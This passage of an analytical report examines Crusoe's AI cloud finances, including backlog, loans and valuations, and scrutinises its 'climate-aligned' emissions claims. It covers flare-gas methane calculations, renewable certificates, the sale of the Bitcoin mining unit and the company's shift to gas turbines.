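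Chips without a customer are harder to borrow against, but a supplier's guarantee can help. Particle.news' *AMD to Backstop $300 Million Goldman Loan for Crusoe AI Chips*, relaying The Information, reports that AMD offered to lease its chips back if Crusoe could not find anyone to use them. The guarantee reportedly lowered Crusoe's interest rate to about 6 percent. It also makes the chips Crusoe buys with the loan weaker evidence of demand than the GPUs for Jane Street.

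### Why $140 billion in contracts is not $140 billion in revenue

Crusoe reports that customers have agreed to pay it more than $140 billion over the life of their contracts, according to Dina. Crusoe would normally count this as revenue only as it provides the service, which may take 15 years. Much of what it has promised does not exist yet. Abilene was supposed to be fully running by mid-2026, but in June only two of its eight buildings were operating. Delays can postpone income, and customers may renegotiate or fail. It is also unclear how much of the total would go to Crusoe's partners in projects such as Abilene.

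Jane Street's $13 billion contract, the largest for the cloud, is about 9 percent of the $140 billion, but comparing totals favors long leases over shorter cloud contracts. If the other $127 billion came entirely from 15-year leases, those would pay about $8.5 billion a year once every building was open, and Jane Street's $2.6 billion a year would be nearly a quarter of the annual total. Measured by electricity, Jane Street's estimated 150 megawatts would be at most 2.5 percent of what Crusoe has under contract.

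The cloud could therefore be a small part of Crusoe's construction plans and still bring in a large share of its revenue. Sacra expects the cloud to provide the "vast majority" of revenue in the coming years, which seems too confident given the number of campuses under construction. A large share of revenue also wouldn't necessarily mean a large share of profit, because the cloud has to pay for chips that may lose their value long before a building does.

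### What investors paid for

Crusoe's valuation rose almost eighteenfold between 2022 and 2026. The four valuations come, in date order, from The Information, Segal and colleagues, Crusoe (2025) and Dina.

| Date | Valuation | What Crusoe was doing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | $1.75 billion | Mining Bitcoin, with the cloud in alpha |
| December 2024 | $2.8 billion | Mining, running the cloud and building Abilene |
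| October 2025 | Over $10 billion | Running the cloud and building campuses, after announcing the sale of the mining business |
| September 2026 | $30.9 billion | Running a larger cloud, building more campuses and making Spark units |

A valuation in a funding round is the price investors paid per share, multiplied by the total number of shares. It covers the whole company, so it includes Crusoe's campuses, factories and the future projects investors hope for, as well as the cloud. The latest valuation also includes the $3.9 billion that Crusoe was raising. Without that money, investors valued the company at about $27 billion.

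The cloud probably contributed to the latest increase in Crusoe's valuation, since Bloomberg's sources said the Jane Street deal helped attract investors. Crusoe would still have to grow a great deal to justify the price. In 2024 investors valued it at about ten times its estimated revenue for the year. At the same ratio, a valuation of $30.9 billion would require about $3.1 billion in annual revenue, somewhat more than Jane Street's average annual payment.

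A stock-market listing would probably settle much of this, because Crusoe would have to publish audited accounts. *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026), from the financial news site HedgeCo, cites an Axios report that Crusoe had met bankers from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley about going public soon. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, reported that Crusoe's competitor Nscale filed for a listing in September. Crusoe apparently had not filed publicly by early December 2026.

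## What became of "climate-aligned" computing

For its first seven years, Crusoe presented its computing as good for the climate. Its mission was to "align the future of computing with the future of the climate". In Crusoe's *ESG Report 2022* (2023), the founders explained that this meant putting computers where they would reduce flaring, lower greenhouse gas emissions or encourage new renewable power. They wrote that Crusoe prevented more than 1.6 tons of emissions for every ton it produced, and that they knew of no other large computing provider that reduced emissions overall. Crusoe estimated that each GPU running on flare gas cut emissions by about 4.4 metric tons a year, roughly as much as taking one gasoline car off the road.

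Crusoe claimed that its computers reduced emissions. This was bolder than saying that they added very little, which a company can say if it runs its computers on wind power. Crusoe used "climate-aligned" for both claims, so it could keep the label when its cloud moved away from the oil fields.

### What a generator saves compared with a flare

Crusoe's generators burn the same gas a flare would, and both emit carbon dioxide. The generators cause less warming because they burn methane that a flare would release. Over 20 years, a ton of methane causes as much warming as 82.5 tons of carbon dioxide, so a small amount of unburned gas can cause more warming than the carbon dioxide from the rest.

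If an oil company sends one ton of methane to a flare that destroys 91 percent of it, the 910 kilograms that burn become 2.5 tons of carbon dioxide. The 90 kilograms that escape count as another 7.4 tons of carbon dioxide, for a total of 9.9. Crusoe says its generators destroy 99.9 percent of the methane. If so, one kilogram escapes and the total is about 2.8 tons, or 71 percent less. Crusoe's own figure is 69 percent. A small difference is expected because gas from an oil well is not pure methane.

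The figure for flares comes from outside the company. Researchers led by the University of Michigan (2022) found that flaring in the United States releases five times as much methane as previously thought. Flares destroy an average of 91.1 percent of their methane, not the 98 percent usually assumed, according to the university's summary of the research, *Fugitive Emissions from Flaring*. If a flare does destroy 98 percent, it leaves only 4.3 tons, and switching to a generator cuts emissions by about 35 percent.

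Measuring methane's warming effect over 20 years also helps Crusoe. Hui Wen Chan, the company's head of sustainability, defended the choice by arguing that methane does most of its damage early and that the Paris climate targets require quick cuts (Chan, 2022, *Crusoe’s GHG footprint and the case for Scope 4 avoided emissions*). The argument is reasonable, but many inventories use 100 years, over which methane counts 29.8 times as much as carbon dioxide per ton. The table shows the emissions that result from one ton of methane, in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

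| Where the methane goes | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Flare that destroys 91 percent | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| Flare that destroys 98 percent | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Crusoe generator that destroys 99.9 percent | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Over 100 years, the generator's advantage falls to 46 percent against the worse flare and 16 percent against the better one.

The right comparison differs from well to well. The Michigan average includes flares that had gone out, so a lit flare in good condition probably destroys more than 91.1 percent of the methane. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2023* (2024) applied the average to all the gas the company captured and claimed 680,500 tons of avoided emissions for the year. If the flares had destroyed 98 percent of the methane, capturing the same gas would have avoided about 147,000 tons.

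Crusoe emitted 433,100 tons that year, mostly from the generators, whose emissions are already counted in the saving. Subtracting the other 122,000 tons would still leave a net saving, but of only about 25,000 tons.

Another weakness of the estimate of 4.4 tons per GPU is that an inefficient chip appears to save more than an efficient one, because it uses more electricity and so makes the generator burn more gas.

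### Whether the oil company would have flared the gas

The calculation assumes that, without Crusoe, the gas would have gone to a flare. Cavness and Chan (2022), in *Minimizing the harm of methane emissions through flare reduction*, wrote that Crusoe worked only where this was obvious. Company policy ruled out using gas that could reasonably reach a market or encouraging anyone to drill for more.

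The assumption seems sound at some sites. In McKenzie County, North Dakota, five oil wells produced more gas than the local pipeline could take, and the regulator had already allowed the operator to flare the excess. Crusoe proposed three generator units that would burn about a million cubic feet of gas a day. It estimated that they avoided more than 45,000 tons of emissions in a year.

Other uses are harder to defend. *A New Technology For Flare Mitigation* (Cavness, 2021), a set of slides for North Dakota legislators considering a tax credit for such systems, also recommended Crusoe's equipment as a way to drill wells before a pipeline arrived and for "production from otherwise stranded areas". Without Crusoe, operators might not have drilled some of those wells for years. The right comparison would then be with no emissions, and every ton of methane burned in the generator would add 2.8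 tons of carbon dioxide, not counting emissions from burning the oil. This did not break Crusoe's policy, which was about drilling for gas, but it weakens the claim that Crusoe always reduced emissions. The slides do not show how often operators used the equipment this way.

If the oil company could have sold the gas, a buyer would have burned it in a furnace or power plant, where much less methane escapes than from a poor flare. Most of Crusoe's emissions reduction would then disappear. Regulation could also make flaring the wrong baseline. In December 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule to end routine flaring and make operators find a use for stranded gas. Crusoe welcomed the rule, which could bring it customers. But an operator that may not flare has to find another solution anyway, so Crusoe can claim credit only for cutting emissions further than that solution would.

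Crusoe also sold some of its emissions reductions. The German environment agency issued certificates for a group of its sites in Montana, and an oil company bought the certificates to meet its own legal duty to cut emissions, so Crusoe's cloud customers could not fairly claim the same reductions.

### What the cloud ran on

The first cloud servers, in Montana, used electricity from flare gas. By the time the cloud opened to the public, Crusoe was already installing GPUs elsewhere. In October 2023, Crusoe said that its new capacity ran on "100% carbon free energy", a description that excludes flare gas because burning it emits carbon dioxide. For 2023, Crusoe reported that about one-third of the cloud's electricity came from flare gas and two-thirds from renewable energy at other companies' data centers.

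The renewable share was grid power used by Crusoe's GPUs in a Digital Realty data center, probably the one in Houston. Digital Realty covered that use with virtual power purchase agreements and renewable energy certificates. In a virtual agreement, the buyer promises a wind farm a fixed price for its output and receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour, but the electricity goes to whichever grid the wind farm supplies. The buyer can also buy certificates separately.

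How much this helps the climate depends on the contract. If a buyer signs before construction, a guaranteed steady price can help pay for a new wind farm. Buying spare certificates from an old wind farm may change almost nothing. In either case, gas or coal plants may still be supplying the grid when the GPUs are running. Crusoe did not publish enough detail to show how much new wind power its contracts helped pay for.

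Crusoe's 2023 emissions from purchased electricity were zero by the market-based method, which takes certificates into account, and 214,500 tons by the location-based method, which uses the average emissions of the local grid. Much of the latter probably came from Bitcoin machines at other companies' sites rather than from the cloud. When Crusoe (2024) released its results, Lochmiller called the company "the world's only carbon reducing computing company". By its own account, Crusoe had avoided over 55 percent more emissions than it produced, but that margin falls to 5 percent with the location-based figure.

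Certificates can also make a large difference to the emissions Microsoft reports. Its market-based emissions from electricity rose tenfold in 2025, and S&P Global (2026) links the increase partly to Microsoft's move away from certificates bought separately from power.

Crusoe's site in Iceland has a much better claim to being "climate-aligned." The country's grid runs almost entirely on hydropower and geothermal energy, so the GPUs use clean electricity at all hours, with or without certificates. In its report for 2023, Crusoe said that about 65 percent of the outside capacity it had contracted for the cloud as of that December drew directly on such sources. That figure measured contracted capacity rather than capacity in use, and Crusoe planned to install the Icelandic machines during 2024.

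By the end of 2024, most of the GPUs were in Iceland, according to Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024*. Crusoe also had 5 megawatts at an Equinix data center in Culpeper, Virginia, where Equinix matched the electricity with wind and solar power. Nanos and colleagues later listed a 12-megawatt site in Norway, with plans to expand it to 52. Chan (2026) wrote in *Crusoe's 2025 Impact Report* that Crusoe matched all of the cloud's electricity in 2025 with renewable energy. It did this through direct supply in Iceland and Norway, and through virtual agreements and certificates elsewhere. Chan did not say how much came from each.

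Flare gas still supplied 87 percent of the company's electricity in 2024. The leased cloud sites shared the other 13 percent with offices, factories and some mining machines. Nearly all of the emissions saving from flare gas, whatever its true size, therefore came from Bitcoin mining. The cloud probably added little to emissions in Iceland. How much it added in Virginia and Texas depends on how much credit one gives to certificates.

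### The sale to NYDIG

On March 25, 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that it would sell its Bitcoin mining operation, including Digital Flare Mitigation, to NYDIG, a Bitcoin and power company. The business had installed more than 425 modular data centers, with over 250 megawatts of capacity, across seven states and Argentina. About 135 employees were to move to NYDIG. The companies did not disclose the price, but CNBC's *Crusoe Energy sells bitcoin mining unit to focus on ‘huge opportunity’* reported that Crusoe would keep a major equity stake in the combined business.

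The sale did not shut down the generators. FF News reported that NYDIG would expand the business and that its sister company, Stone Ridge Energy, controlled a large amount of US natural gas production. It is unclear whether NYDIG kept Crusoe's policy of using only gas that could not reach a market. By the time Crusoe completed the sale later in 2025, the business had captured more than 27 billion cubic feet of gas and avoided 3.4 million tons of emissions, according to Chan.

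The founders defended the decision on the day they announced it. In *Powering the future of AI, responsibly*, Lochmiller and Cavness (2025) argued that AI needed computing quickly and that no single energy source suited every site. They wrote that "better is better even if it isn't yet perfect" and wanted an "optimized mix" for each site and customer, with cleaner technology added over time.

This defense is incomplete because "better" depends on the alternative. At an oil well, Crusoe could compare its generator with a flare. At a large new data center, a gas turbine is better than a diesel generator but worse than waiting for wind power, and it may be worse than the grid. The flare-gas business was the only part of Crusoe with a serious claim to reduce emissions, so the charge that Crusoe sold the basis for its climate claims is largely fair to the company as a whole. It is less fair to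 the cloud, which had mostly stopped using flare gas before the sale.

### Gas now, nuclear power later

INSEAD's case study *Crusoe and the AI Power Shock* (2026) describes Crusoe as a former climate start-up that now backs its data centers "almost entirely with new natural gas generation". At Abilene, Crusoe planned a 350-megawatt gas plant, which it said would supply power to the campus sooner and replace diesel as backup. Nanos and colleagues reported that Crusoe has also ordered 29 gas turbines from GE Vernova, enough for more than a gigawatt. In June 2026, Crusoe announced an agreement with Bergen Engines for about 750 megawatts more.

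A turbine of this kind emits roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If Crusoe ran one gigawatt of these turbines all year, they would emit about 4.4 million tons, more than the flare-gas business avoided in its whole life. Turbines kept for backup would emit far less. The US grid average that Crusoe uses in its own accounts is 0.352 tons per megawatt-hour, so the turbines would emit about 40 percent more than the grid for the same amount of electricity.

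Crusoe chose Abilene partly for its wind power, some of which goes to waste when the grid cannot carry it. In 2024 the western zone of the Texas grid lost 5.3 terawatt-hours of wind and solar power this way, according to Crusoe. The Abilene campus would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year at its full 1.2 gigawatts. Even if Crusoe could capture and store all of the wasted power, it would cover only about half of the campus's demand.

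Most of the cleaner projects have yet to be built. Chan lists a plan with Blue Energy to convert a site from gas to nuclear power by 2031, and 12 gigawatt-hours of iron-air batteries from Form Energy, enough to run a campus the size of Abilene for ten hours. In July 2026, Crusoe announced a partnership with another reactor company, Aalo Atomics. These projects could eventually support the founders' case for gradual improvement, but Crusoe had already signed preliminary terms for a small reactor by the time it published its report for 2023. Crusoe and Redwood Materials have already built a solar and battery site with 12 megawatts of panels.

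### A new name and a new mission

Crusoe dropped "Energy" from its name gradually, apparently without an announcement. Cavness's 2021 slides came from "Crusoe Energy Systems Inc.", while the company's first environmental report, in 2023, mostly used "Crusoe". Its press releases still directed readers to crusoeenergy.com that October, but its June 2024 impact report gave the address as crusoe.ai. Legal documents used the older name for longer. In 2025, Davis Polk's *NYDIG acquisition of Crusoe Energy's bitcoin mining operations*, a notice from the buyer's lawyers, still named the seller as Crusoe Energy Systems LLC.

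Old press releases on Crusoe's website don't reliably show when the change happened, because someone has edited them. An earlier copy of the June 2024 announcement (Crusoe, 2024) begins with "Crusoe Energy Systems LLC", but the version now on the site begins with "Crusoe Technologies LLC". The October 2023 announcement of the cloud's expansion also has the newer name, next to a contact address that still ends in crusoeenergy.com.

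Crusoe dropped the climate from its mission statement between June and December 2025, at least ten weeks after announcing the sale to NYDIG. It still used the old mission in that announcement and in its impact report for 2024. *Powering progress* (Chan, 2025), which introduced the report on June 3, 2025, described the company's goal as a "climate-aligned future for computing". A year later, Chan wrote that Crusoe had "formalized" a new mission during 2025, "to accelerate the abundance of energy and intelligence".
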